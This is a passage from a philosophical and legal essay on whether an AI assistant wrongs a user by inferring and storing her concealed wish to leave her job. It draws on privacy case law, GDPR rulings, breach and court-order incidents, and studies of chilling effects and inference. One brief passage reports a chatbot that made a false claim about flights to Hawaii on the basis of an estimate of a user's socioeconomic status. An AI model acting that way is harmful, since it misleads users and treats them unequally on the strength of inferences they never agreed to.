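Something like this happened when Green and colleagues replaced the private details in the models' reasoning. Two of the models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, revealed just as much in their answers as before. A further experiment showed that this was because they relied on the personal data in the original prompt rather than the copy in their reasoning.

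Rewriting what the system remembers doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite a test in which summarising a user's history made it 64% to 76% less likely that an attacker could extract exact strings planted there. Summarising protects the user's wording, but a summary is useful because it keeps what matters for later decisions. In their own experiments, the strongest defence against outsiders who studied an agent's choices also made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

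A separate store would help if the answering model couldn't make the inference itself. Suppose it saw only Mara's latest message. With one question instead of four, its estimate would reach only 0.25. But it would also be a worse assistant, since it would forget everything else she had told it. Engineers have methods that aim to block a particular inference while keeping the rest, but locking a database doesn't do that. And if the company relies on the answering model being too weak to connect the questions, the protection may end when it installs a better model, even if the database hasn't been touched.

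### If only use is wrong, what counts as use?

Suppose the colleague reaches 0.65 and tells Mara's father. Nobody at the company decided to act on the estimate or reveal it. Someone who thinks that only deliberate use or disclosure can wrong Mara would have to say that the company hasn't wronged her, even though its product gave her away. They could blame the colleague instead. But people are usually responsible for some of what they let happen through carelessness, and the company could have noticed the difference by changing the estimate and comparing the replies. Mara's complaint would be like that of a patient at a clinic whose staff never mention her illness but always seat her in the same corner of the waiting room.

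He could avoid this conclusion by counting any influence on the system's behaviour as use, but he would then have to condemn far more than he probably intended. When Mara asks about flats in another city, the assistant has to guess whether she wants to live in one or rent it out, and a sensible guess makes its answer more useful. The guess influences the reply, but on Bumbăcea's suggestion she permitted it by asking, so she has no grounds for complaint.

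A more plausible version of the view would say that only some influences wrong people, perhaps those that reveal a secret to someone the person is hiding it from and those that use the inference against her. The chatbot's false claim about flights to Hawaii is a good example of the second kind. It would have misled a real traveller because of an estimate of her socioeconomic status, and it would hardly matter to her whether anyone had intended that. But this version no longer limits wrongs to deliberate uses of an inference, and it makes the company responsible for finding out what effects its estimates have.

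The evidence undermines the assumption that an inference is unused simply because nobody has chosen to use it. It does not show that inferring Mara's preference is wrong in itself, because the experiments are about systems in which the inference has effects. If an estimate had no effects, the original question would remain. An access theorist would also have less reason to say that Mara had lost privacy to the assistant, since an estimate that guides nothing is harder to count as a belief. Mara might still have reason to worry about a breach or a court order.

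No such test exists for people, because nobody can reset Leo's credence to 0.1 and repeat the lunch to see whether he behaves differently. He may sincerely believe that he treats Mara exactly as before and not notice that he has become gentler with her or stopped asking about her plans for next year. If every influence of this kind wronged her, hardly anyone could innocently know a friend's secret. We seem to expect only that Leo will try not to reveal her secret and won't use it against her. If his awkwardness reveals it, she may be upset but will probably forgive him. The company has less of an excuse because it can run the test on its system.

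## Is the risk that a stored inference gets out already an injury?

Suppose the company runs that test and the assistant passes. Changing the estimate of whether Mara wants to leave the firm doesn't affect any reply, and no employee opens her profile. But the estimate still exists, so someone could steal it, a court could demand it, or the company could later decide to sell it. Mara might object that the company has put her at risk, even if none of these things happens.

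She objects more to storage than to inference. If the assistant had reached the 0.9 estimate while answering her fourth question and then discarded it, a thief would have nothing to steal. So the argument from risk shows at most that a company wrongs people by keeping its inferences about them without a good enough reason, not that modeling always wrongs them.

### Is the danger of abuse a privacy matter?

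Marmor thinks that most worries about abuse aren't really about privacy. The law protects medical records so strictly partly because employers might refuse to hire an applicant if they learned she had cancer. In Marmor's view, that protection serves an additional interest in not having particular people misuse particular information. Marmor describes the right to privacy itself as a right to "a reasonably predictable and secure environment" in which people have some control over how they present themselves (quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2014).

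If Marmor is right, Mara's fear that the firm might push her out early isn't a privacy complaint. It could still be another kind of complaint, and she has little reason to care about the distinction. His account also allows risk to matter in another way. If Mara's secret could come out at any time, her environment is less secure than she thinks, even if everyone who learned it would treat her kindly.

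Munch defends the more common view that the danger of abuse partly explains why violating privacy is wrong. Marmor argues mainly from examples, so Munch offers others in which we seem to see a violation because of that danger. He also points out that someone who pries risks uncovering something ruinous, even if he happens to find nothing that anyone could use. Munch compares this with Scanlon's example of a man who buys rat poison to kill his wife. Buying poison harms nobody, but here it is a step in a plan to do harm, and getting at someone's information can be too.

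The company is more like a man who keeps rat poison in an unlocked cupboard than like the poisoner, because it has no plan to hurt Mara. Whether the man wrongs his visitors depends on how likely someone is to take the poison, how bad the result would be, and why he keeps it. A farmer with rats in his barn has a good reason to keep it. But by definition, nobody is using the estimate of what Mara wants, so the company has little to justify even a small risk. It could answer that the estimate might help her one day, but then it can't also promise that the estimate will stay unused.

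Leo poses a risk too, since he might let her secret slip at a party. But unlike the company, he can't delete what he knows.

### How chat records have got out

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and sought users' ChatGPT conversations as evidence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), a federal court in New York in January 2026 upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

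Wang thought OpenAI hadn't shown any danger to its users' privacy, given that OpenAI would de-identify the logs and a protective order would limit what the other side could do with them (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). OpenAI called the demand an invasion of its users' privacy but says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has since complied.

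In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing books and news articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the same order covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president. People who confide in diaries therefore run this risk too. From May to September 2025, an earlier order in the case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

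All these orders concerned what users typed and what ChatGPT answered, not any profile OpenAI might hold. Such logs would contain an inference only if the chatbot had stated it, and Mara's assistant never mentioned its estimate.

A warrant is more dangerous to a particular person, because its purpose is to find out about her. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what seemed to be the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators knew two of a suspect's prompts and wanted records that would identify the user and show what else the user had asked. They were not seeking OpenAI's conclusions about anyone.

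Security failures have exposed both conversations and account details. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations from accounts on OpenAI's developer platform, but no conversations. The locations were simple inferences that Mixpanel had made from people's browsers, though few people would consider the city they live in a concealed preference.

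A company can also change its mind about how it uses people's data, without any break-in. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it shows people in most countries. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not base advertisements on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation, but changing jobs was not among the subjects it named. Here the company itself uses its inferences, whereas in the other cases outsiders got messages or account details and would have had to draw their own conclusions.

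### Could someone draw the conclusion again from the messages?

Someone who stole a person's messages could often draw the same inference from them. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a single Reddit post. The writer complained about an intersection where he always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that he lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Someone who stole all of Mara's messages could similarly put them into a chatbot and ask whether she seemed happy at work, without needing the assistant's stored 0.9.

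The sample in the copyright case would tell him much less. Suppose Mara had used ChatGPT for her questions and that OpenAI drew its 20 million logs at random from 20 billion. Each conversation then had a chance of one in a thousand of being in the sample. If she had had 200 conversations, the chance that at least one of them was included would be

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

But if she had asked her four questions in four separate conversations, the chance that the sample contained all four would be one in a trillion. A lawyer who read only one question would reach a credence of at most 0.25, and he wouldn't know whose it was. Removing names doesn't make people unrecognisable, because they mention their towns and employers, and the hook turn example shows how little information a model may need. Still, when messages give her away only in combination, a random sample is unlikely to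 include them all.

A stored estimate removes this protection. The entry "wants to leave job: 0.9" records in one line what had to be inferred from four questions, and it may remain after the company deletes those questions. A thief could also sort a million profiles by that entry in seconds, but with only the messages, he would have to run a model over a million histories.

But when the company keeps everything and a thief takes it all, the estimate adds little to the danger. Mara would then have nearly the same complaint against a company that stored her messages and never modeled her. Ogbogu therefore concludes that legislators should get companies to audit what their models can infer as well as what they store. Rights to see, correct and delete records are based on the assumption that the danger lies in particular records, but a model that can make the inference can make it again.

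### Ten years or thirty days

Suppose that in each year there is a 1% chance that Mara's profile gets out by some route. The figure is invented, but it shows how much depends on the length of storage. If the risk stays the same from year to year, the chance that the profile has got out within $t$ years is

$$1 - 0.99^{t}.$$

This comes to about 9.6% over ten years and about 0.08% over thirty days, where $t$ is 30/365. A company that deletes the profile after a month therefore avoids over 99% of the risk of storing it for ten years.

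Real retention periods differ by nearly as much. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users of its chatbot Claude whether it could train models on their conversations. For those who agreed, it extended storage from 30 days to five years. At the invented rate, the longer period would raise the chance of exposure from 0.08% to 4.9%.

Deleting only the estimate would achieve much less if the company kept Mara's questions for ten years. A company that deletes messages after a month but keeps its conclusions for ten years may look careful to its users while keeping the part that is easiest to abuse.

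Databases tend to leak as a whole, so a company with a million profiles is more likely to lose none of them or nearly all of them than to lose about 96,000. Mara's own risk of exposure is the same whether profiles leak together or separately. But a leak matters only while she has something to hide. If she leaves the firm after two years, her family would learn nothing new from a leak in the ninth year, and the chance of a leak before she leaves is only about 2%. Someone who wishes she had never had children, by contrast, could have reason to hide it for the rest of her life.

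### The letter in the desk drawer

American courts have had to decide whether a record can injure the person it describes even if nobody sends it to anyone. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared consumers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If a name seemed to match, the company put an alert in that person's credit file. The inference was crude because many people share a name. A group of 8,185 people sued, arguing that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, as federal law required.

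In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision on damages depended on whether TransUnion had shared a person's file. TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of these people to other businesses, and the Court held that they had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but both sides agreed that TransUnion had not given their information to any potential creditor in the seven months at issue. The Court compared their files to a defamatory letter left unsent in a desk drawer, which harms no one, and held that they had suffered no concrete harm and so could not claim damages.

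The 6,332 class members argued, among other things, that the information had reached TransUnion's own employees and the firms that printed its letters. The Court replied that they had raised the point too late and that it would have failed anyway, because a defamation claim generally needs evidence that the document was "actually read" and "not merely processed". By that standard, a company does not publish Mara's estimate by having its software handle it. Macnish's version of the access account gives a similar answer, for the different reason that computers don't understand what they process.

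The plaintiffs also pointed out that their claims covered 46 months, not seven. All of them had requested copies of their reports, which people usually do before a transaction that involves a credit check, so they argued that many of their files had probably been sent out in the other months. The Court called this a serious argument but required proof that particular people's files had been sent.

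Their remaining argument was that TransUnion could have released the alerts at any moment, and that this risk was itself a harm. The Court accepted that someone who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a judge to stop whatever creates it. But it was persuaded that risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages. Suppose a woman is driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the road. She can sue if he hits her, but as TransUnion's lawyer argued, she would ordinarily have no cause to sue if she got home safely.

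The Court added that the 6,332 had not shown that disclosure was likely, or even that they knew about the alerts. Many would have learned of their supposed injury only when they received compensation for it. The Court left open whether distress at knowing of such a risk could count as a harm. In the United States, Mara might therefore have a better case if she found out about her profile and lost sleep over it than if she never knew. Calo similarly counts unwelcome awareness of being observed as a harm in itself.

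The example of the reckless driver supports Mara's case more than the Court's conclusion does. Once the woman is home, she has no loss for him to compensate. But if she had seen him in her mirror, she could fairly have demanded that he slow down, even though he hadn't hit her. People can have a claim against being put in danger even if they have no claim to compensation once the danger has passed. So Mara may be entitled to object to the company keeping the estimate, even if "injury" is the wrong word for what it does to her. She would have to show that the risk is unreasonable, because careful drivers put her at risk every day without wronging her.

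The decision doesn't settle whether TransUnion wronged the 6,332. Both sides assumed for the purposes of the case that the company had breached its legal duty to them, and the Court asked only whether the breach had harmed them enough to let them sue for damages in federal court. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* records that the Court split 5–4, with three justices joining a dissent by Clarence Thomas. By the majority's account, Thomas thought it enough that the company had breached a duty Congress had framed as owed to individuals, which comes close to allowing lawsuits over harmless wrongs.

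The Court's reasoning also depended heavily on comparing the alerts with defamation, which requires an audience because the law of defamation protects reputation. If the Court had compared them with intrusion, which requires no audience, the unsent letter would have been less relevant. But that comparison would have been harder to make, because TransUnion hadn't intruded on anyone to get people's names.

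### A template made from photographs

An appeal court had already made the comparison with intrusion in a case about Facebook. The company's Tag Suggestions feature, launched in 2010, took measurements of faces in users' uploaded photographs, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and ears. It compared these with its stored templates for people it already recognised, then suggested whom to name in the picture. An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before obtaining such a scan, and users in Illinois sued because Facebook hadn't done so.

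In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that developing a face template without consent "invades an individual's private affairs and concrete interests", which was enough to let the users sue. The court rejected Facebook's argument, reported in *Ninth Circuit Opens the Floodgates to Privacy Litigation*, that collecting data injures nobody unless there is a harmful disclosure or a real risk of one.

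This helps someone who thinks that a derived record can injure by itself. The Illinois law covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, so it regulates what a company extracts from the material a person has shared. On this reading, at least for faces, Illinois denies companies the freedom that Mainz's Inference Principle would allow. But a face template is a measurement, and it does not reveal what the person wants.

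The court also relied heavily on what Facebook could do later. With a template, Facebook could identify someone in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs that people uploaded each day, and work out when she had been at a particular place. The court thought it likely that the template could also be used to recognise her in a surveillance photo taken in the street, and suggested that it might even unlock her phone. The Illinois legislature had reasoned similarly, noting that people can change a compromised social security number but not their faces. This is again the argument from risk, and it is weaker for Mara because her wish, unlike a face, may be gone in a year.

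The court also gave a reason that doesn't depend on risk. It observed that privacy claims at common law don't always require any further consequence, and that taking and keeping people's face data without consent was the harm the statute aimed to prevent. It contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a car park had unlawfully printed the full expiry date of a customer's card on his receipt. That customer had no injury to sue over because nobody else saw the receipt.

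Mara's profile resembles the receipt in that no human has seen it, and the template in that the company made it and holds it. But *Patel* doesn't show how the court would have treated an unused template, because Facebook used its templates to suggest names. The Illinois law also wouldn't cover Mara's messages, because its definition of biometric identifiers excludes writing samples. And *Patel* came two years before *TransUnion*, so it doesn't address the argument about unsent letters.

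English judges have gone further on damages. In *Gulati*, a case about newspaper journalists who had hacked people's voicemail, the Court of Appeal allowed compensation for the intrusion itself, separate from any distress and without requiring publication. But the journalists had no right to listen to the messages, so the judgment supports a claim by someone whose keystrokes a hacker read much more strongly than a claim by someone who chose to type her questions to an assistant.

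### Inferences under European law

European data-protection law applies even if the data are never disclosed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), storing personal data counts as processing them, and personal data can include opinions and assessments of a person as well as facts she supplied. A company must have a legal basis for the processing and a specified purpose, and it must not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. If a company has no use for an estimate it holds, it is hard to say what purpose justifies keeping it.

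The GDPR gives stronger protection to data that reveal certain sensitive matters, including health, political opinions and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to data that reveal such matters only by inference. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required an official body to publish online any declarations it received under the law, which could name a person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court treated the declarations as sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data about the customer even if the medicines are only probably for that customer.

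On this approach, how carefully a company must treat a fact depends partly on what others could infer from it, whether or not anyone has done so yet. This makes sense when anyone who holds the messages can make the inference again. But wanting to leave a job isn't a sensitive category, so only the ordinary rules would protect Mara unless her profile also suggested, for example, that she wanted to leave because she was ill.

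A case against the Austrian postal service comes closest to hers. Österreichische Post used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political leanings from social and demographic data, so that it could sell addresses to advertisers. It concluded that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. It never told anyone else, but he found out. He had not consented and was offended by the label. He said that the company's keeping it had upset him, damaged his trust and left him feeling exposed, and he asked for 1,000 euros in compensation.

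The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person seeking compensation for a breach of the GDPR must show that the breach caused him damage. The damage can be non-material, and national courts may not reject a claim because the damage isn't serious enough. On compensation, EU law is therefore closer to *TransUnion* than one might expect, since a person who never learns of the inference would have trouble showing damage under either. But the European company may still have broken the law by holding the inference, and a regulator can order it to stop before anyone is harmed.

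In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects people too weakly because it gives them less control over the conclusions drawn about them than over the data used to draw them. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether its data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

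The company's estimate about Mara would do well on reliability, since it is correct and her questions are good evidence for it. It would do badly on relevance if the company had no purpose for which it needed to know whether she wanted to leave. In that case, the proposal would let her object that the company drew a conclusion about her that it had no need to draw, even if the conclusion is correct and is never disclosed or stolen.

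It doesn't follow that Mara has a matching moral right. Legislators may reasonably ban a practice because they can't tell the harmless cases from the dangerous ones, or because a clear rule is easier to enforce, and neither reason shows that every company that breaks the rule wrongs somebody. Nor does the lack of a legal remedy show that nobody was wronged, since people wrong their friends by breaking promises that no court would enforce. Wachter and Mittelstadt are also writing about organisations that draw conclusions about many people and can be asked to record their reasons. Nobody would expect Leo to justify in advance what he concludes about a colleague over lunch. If the company has stricter moral duties than he does, the most likely reasons are that it chose to make the estimate, can easily delete it, and leaves Mara exposed to strangers until it does.

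## How do people behave when they know they are being modeled, and what do they object to?

Suppose Mara reads that assistants like hers estimate which users want to leave their jobs. She still needs to know how long a notice period is, but she may decide not to ask. Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when people hold back lawful speech or conduct because they think someone is watching or modeling them.

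Courts and scholars have often doubted that chilling effects are real, partly because the questions people don't ask are hard to count. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a complaint that the Army had chilled free expression by gathering data on civilians, because a subjective chill was no substitute for a specific, objective harm. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic statement of the theory, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. Snowden's revelations in June 2013 let researchers look for such effects by comparing what people did before and after the news.

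### Reading and searching after Snowden

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He also had 415 internet users rate the topics from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 1.95 for how likely they would be to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about a topic, but 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

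The articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before the revelations and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%. But their readership had been rising until then, so comparing averages could mislead. Penney therefore fitted separate trends to the months before and after the revelations, and found a drop between them equal to over 30% of the views in May 2013. Much of the variation came from a single article, on Hamas, which drew over a million views in July 2014 because of the war in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and monthly views rose steadily before the revelations and fell steadily afterwards.

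Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points to explain. To check whether surveillance explained the rest, Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, those of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", by only 2%, and those of articles on security agencies by 19%. Penney calls the drop for security agencies statistically insignificant. His appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, but it was no longer significant after he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months. Before that correction, the fall specific to terrorism was 24 percentage points when compared with the infrastructure articles and 7 when compared with the security agency articles.

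Penney had no true control group, because the news could have reached anyone. He also couldn't tell whether people had read about the same subjects elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would make the later fall look steeper.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches instead. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they covered 282 search terms in eleven countries and had independent raters judge how sensitive each term was. After the revelations, people became less likely to use terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney cites a fall of 5%. In a note published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker explained that she thought there were many reasons to expect no effect, including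 lack of interest.

*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that there had been a small but definite change in the United States, though it called it a wild exaggeration to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It reported that searches for words that might interest the government had decreased slightly, while overall search volume kept increasing.

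Priceonomics reports that Americans didn't cut back on searches that were merely personally sensitive, such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", though people in other countries did. Fear of a government may therefore affect behaviour differently from embarrassment before other people. This matters for Mara because her secret is personal and would not interest the police.

### Speaking up, and feeling less comfortable

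People who think that most others disagree with them are less likely to state their political views in public, a tendency that researchers call the *spiral of silence*. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes how Stoycheff studied the effect of surveillance on this tendency. She showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. According to Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who supported surveillance spoke up more when they thought they were in the majority and less when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly. These two groups made up most of the participants.

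The finding that surveillance silences the people who approve of it is odd, though perhaps they take it more seriously. The result comes from one invented post about one war, and dividing 255 people by their attitudes leaves fairly small groups, so the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a longer experiment, with a representative sample, on *dataveillance*, the routine monitoring of people through their digital traces. When the same people had more exposure to it, they felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things about themselves online. But people with greater total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than those with less. So a reminder of dataveillance may unsettle people without making them permanently more guarded than others. Because the experiment measured comfort, it doesn't show whether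 people changed what they did online.

Penney's later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked people how they would react to four hypothetical scenarios. Their answers show what they expect to do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

Together, the studies make it likely that news of government surveillance discouraged some lawful reading and searching, though probably less than headlines suggested. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a software company can't arrest anyone and people ask assistants for help with problems they can't easily leave unsolved. People who do try to hold back may withhold the wrong things. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that users struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text, or to rewrite it to prevent the inference.

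### When choices stop being evidence

If people change what they do because someone is drawing conclusions from it, those conclusions become less reliable. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) prove an extreme version of this in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*. When someone picks one thing from a menu, economists usually conclude that she prefers it to everything else on the menu. Cummings and colleagues suppose that the chooser knows this and cares about what her choice reveals as well as what she gets.

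Say the assistant offers Mara three articles, on resigning, on taking over a family firm and on using spreadsheets. If she picks article $x$ from a menu $A$, she gets the pair

$$\bigl(x,\ \{(x,y) : y \in A,\ y \neq x\}\bigr),$$

that is, the article together with all the comparisons that her choice reveals. Cummings and colleagues assume that she ranks such pairs. If she picks spreadsheets, she may be most interested in spreadsheets. Or she may be most interested in resigning and unwilling to reveal it.

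Any pattern of choices fits any underlying ranking of the articles, even under two further assumptions about Mara's preferences. The first is that they are *monotone*, meaning that for any given article, she would always rather reveal less. The second is that they are *separable*, meaning that she has an underlying ranking of the articles that stays the same whatever the observer learns. An observer could therefore offer Mara every possible menu and still be unable to rule out any ranking.

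This happens because neither assumption covers how much she minds revealing one thing compared with another. Picking the article on resigning over the other two reveals two comparisons, and picking the one on spreadsheets reveals two different ones, so a general wish to reveal less doesn't favour either choice. Whatever Mara picks, one can suppose she didn't want to reveal what the other choices would have shown.

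To learn anything, the observer has to assume more. In the additive model that Cummings and colleagues propose, each article has a value $u(x)$, each revealed comparison has a cost $v(x,y)$, and the chooser picks the article with the highest

$$u(x) - \sum_{y \in A,\ y \neq x} v(x,y).$$

Suppose Mara values the article on resigning at 10 and the one on spreadsheets at 6. Revealing that she prefers the resigning article to the spreadsheet article subtracts 3 from its value to her, and revealing the opposite subtracts nothing. If the assistant offers only these two, she picks the resigning article, because $10 - 3 = 7$ is more than 6. The assistant then adds the article on taking over a family firm, which she values at only 1. Picking the resigning article would now also reveal that she prefers it to the family firm article, which subtracts another 5. Revealing that she prefers the spreadsheet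 article to the family firm article subtracts only 1. The resigning article is now worth $10 - 3 - 5 = 2$ to her and the spreadsheet article $6 - 1 = 5$, so she switches to the spreadsheet article.

An observer who sees the switch and assumes the additive model can infer from her evasion that the new article added more to the cost of picking resigning than to the cost of picking spreadsheets. The model can also turn out to be false. If some choices imply that the article added more to the cost of resigning and others imply the reverse, no costs could explain them all. Cummings and colleagues construct a set of six choices among four options that fails in this way, with three of the options forming a circle.

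Mara might also worry that the assistant will notice she is avoiding a subject. Cummings and colleagues account for this by assuming that people can also care about what their choices reveal about their wish for privacy, and so on through any number of levels. The observer still can't rule out any ranking without stronger assumptions.

This result concerns certainty, however, and an assistant that can't rule out a ranking may still have good evidence that it is unlikely, provided it knows something about how often people hold back. Suppose that 60% of people who want to leave their jobs would ask each of Mara's four questions, compared with 20% of contented people. Each question then triples the odds, as before. If people learn about the modeling and a third of those who want to leave and would have asked now stay quiet, 40% of that group ask. Each question then only doubles the odds, and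 all four bring the credence to 0.64 instead of 0.9. If two-thirds stay quiet, the questions provide no evidence either way. But if contented people hold back in the same proportion, each question is still equally strong evidence, although the assistant hears fewer of them.

Modeling concealed preferences can make its own evidence less reliable if people find out about it and those with something to hide react most strongly. This gives the modeler a reason not to disclose it. Cummings and colleagues suggest this as one reason the NSA and Google seemed reluctant to discuss what they monitored.

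### Do people object to the inference or to its use?

Monteiro and colleagues built the tool that draws conclusions from people's ChatGPT histories, and their study comes closest to showing how Mara might react. The 18 participants were regular ChatGPT users in the United States, and 15 used chatbots every day. Each spent about 15 minutes exploring what the tool had inferred about them, then chose one inference in each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. This gave 12 inferences per participant, except for one who had 11, for a total of 215.

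Participants were much more interested than upset or afraid, averaging 4.33 for interest, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for fear on a five-point scale. Their comfort with the inferences averaged about 4, even though the tool had picked roughly half of the inferences for being sensitive. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, who saw an inference that she had persevered through caregiving and heavy coursework, said it brought the struggle back and that she hadn't realised how much she had shared with OpenAI.

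Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Their comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences they rated as both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 they rated as intrusive but unsurprising. One participant didn't dispute the suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her conversations. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised similar concerns about how the system could have known.

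People also disliked being misdescribed. The tool attached someone else's name to one participant and treated another's single request as a habit. Participants judged 166 of the 215 inferences accurate and about 34 inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate inferences (roughly 9%) and 22 of the inaccurate ones (roughly 65%).

The 15 accurate but unwelcome inferences are closer to Mara's case. They tended to concern emotional subjects, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, and professional secrets such as unpublished research. One participant felt that an inference connecting legal records with gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the accurate inferences. For example, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't see why it should remember anything about family or feelings.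 So some people object to inference itself, whether or not anyone has used it against them, though in this study they did so in a small minority of cases.

Their views varied much more with who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI platform used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if third-party tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants who were most concerned about privacy averaged 3.56 for the platform. They tended to see the platform as a party they had chosen to deal with and the others as outsiders. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. One participant thought visible recommendations were less intrusive than a system that changed how it talked to them, which is the kind of use people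 are least likely to notice.

Some participants' remarks bear on whether people who share facts waive their rights over what can be inferred from those facts. One accepted having "signed away that violation" in return for help with emails, which is close to the waiver that Mainz describes. But participants generally didn't treat each prompt as permission to draw lasting conclusions about them. They distinguished telling ChatGPT about themselves from pasting in material for a task, as Rumbold and Wilson would expect if people waive rights only on purpose. Several wanted conclusions to expire when the task ended.

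Eighteen people are too few for precise claims. Even if they had been a random sample, finding that 14 were uncomfortable with something would be compatible with a true share from about 52% to 94%. They were also younger and more familiar with AI than most people, and those most worried about inference may not have wanted to give their chat history to a tool that draws inferences. The tool showed what a system could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT does infer.

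In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) propose that privacy is a shield against harms from the use of personal data, whether someone disclosed the data or an algorithm inferred it. They borrow legal scholar Daniel Solove's example of a religious leader who wants everyone to know his role but no one to discriminate against him for it. A rule against misusing that information would help him, but keeping it secret would not.

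In one study, 400 college and university students imagined an AI system that infers personal data and uses them either to predict who will drop out of a course or to pick the best job candidates. The students said whether they agreed that using each of six types of data would cause each of 14 harms, such as manipulation, discrimination and stereotyping. They expected such harms from the use of demographic data and personality traits, but were much less inclined to see those data as inherently private. They also thought that using traits such as creativity and motivation would lead to biased or inconsistent decisions in education, but not in hiring.

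This supports the view that people care a great deal about how information about them is used, and that asking them whether a fact is "private" misses much of what worries them. But it can't show that they care only about use, because every student judged a system that used its inferences to make a decision about someone. None of them had a chance to object to an inference that nobody used. If privacy is defined as protection against harmful use, Mara's unused estimate can't violate it, but that follows from the definition, not from the students' answers.

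### One secret estimate and a known practice

Chilling depends on what people believe. Mara will hold back if she thinks the assistant is modeling her, even if it isn't, and she will ask her questions as freely as before if it is modeling her and she doesn't know. Penney's figures fit this, since the NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013 and he found the break when the news came out. So chilling can't explain how modeling one person who never suspects it wrongs her.

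It can still count against a general practice, because practices are hard to keep secret. Suppose there is a chance of 1 in 100,000 that any one secret estimate comes to light. A company that models Mara alone will almost certainly never be found out. If it models a million users, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one estimate comes to light is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

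One such case is enough to worry other users, who can't tell whether the company has modeled them too. They may stop asking about notice periods, illnesses or divorce, and go without information they need.

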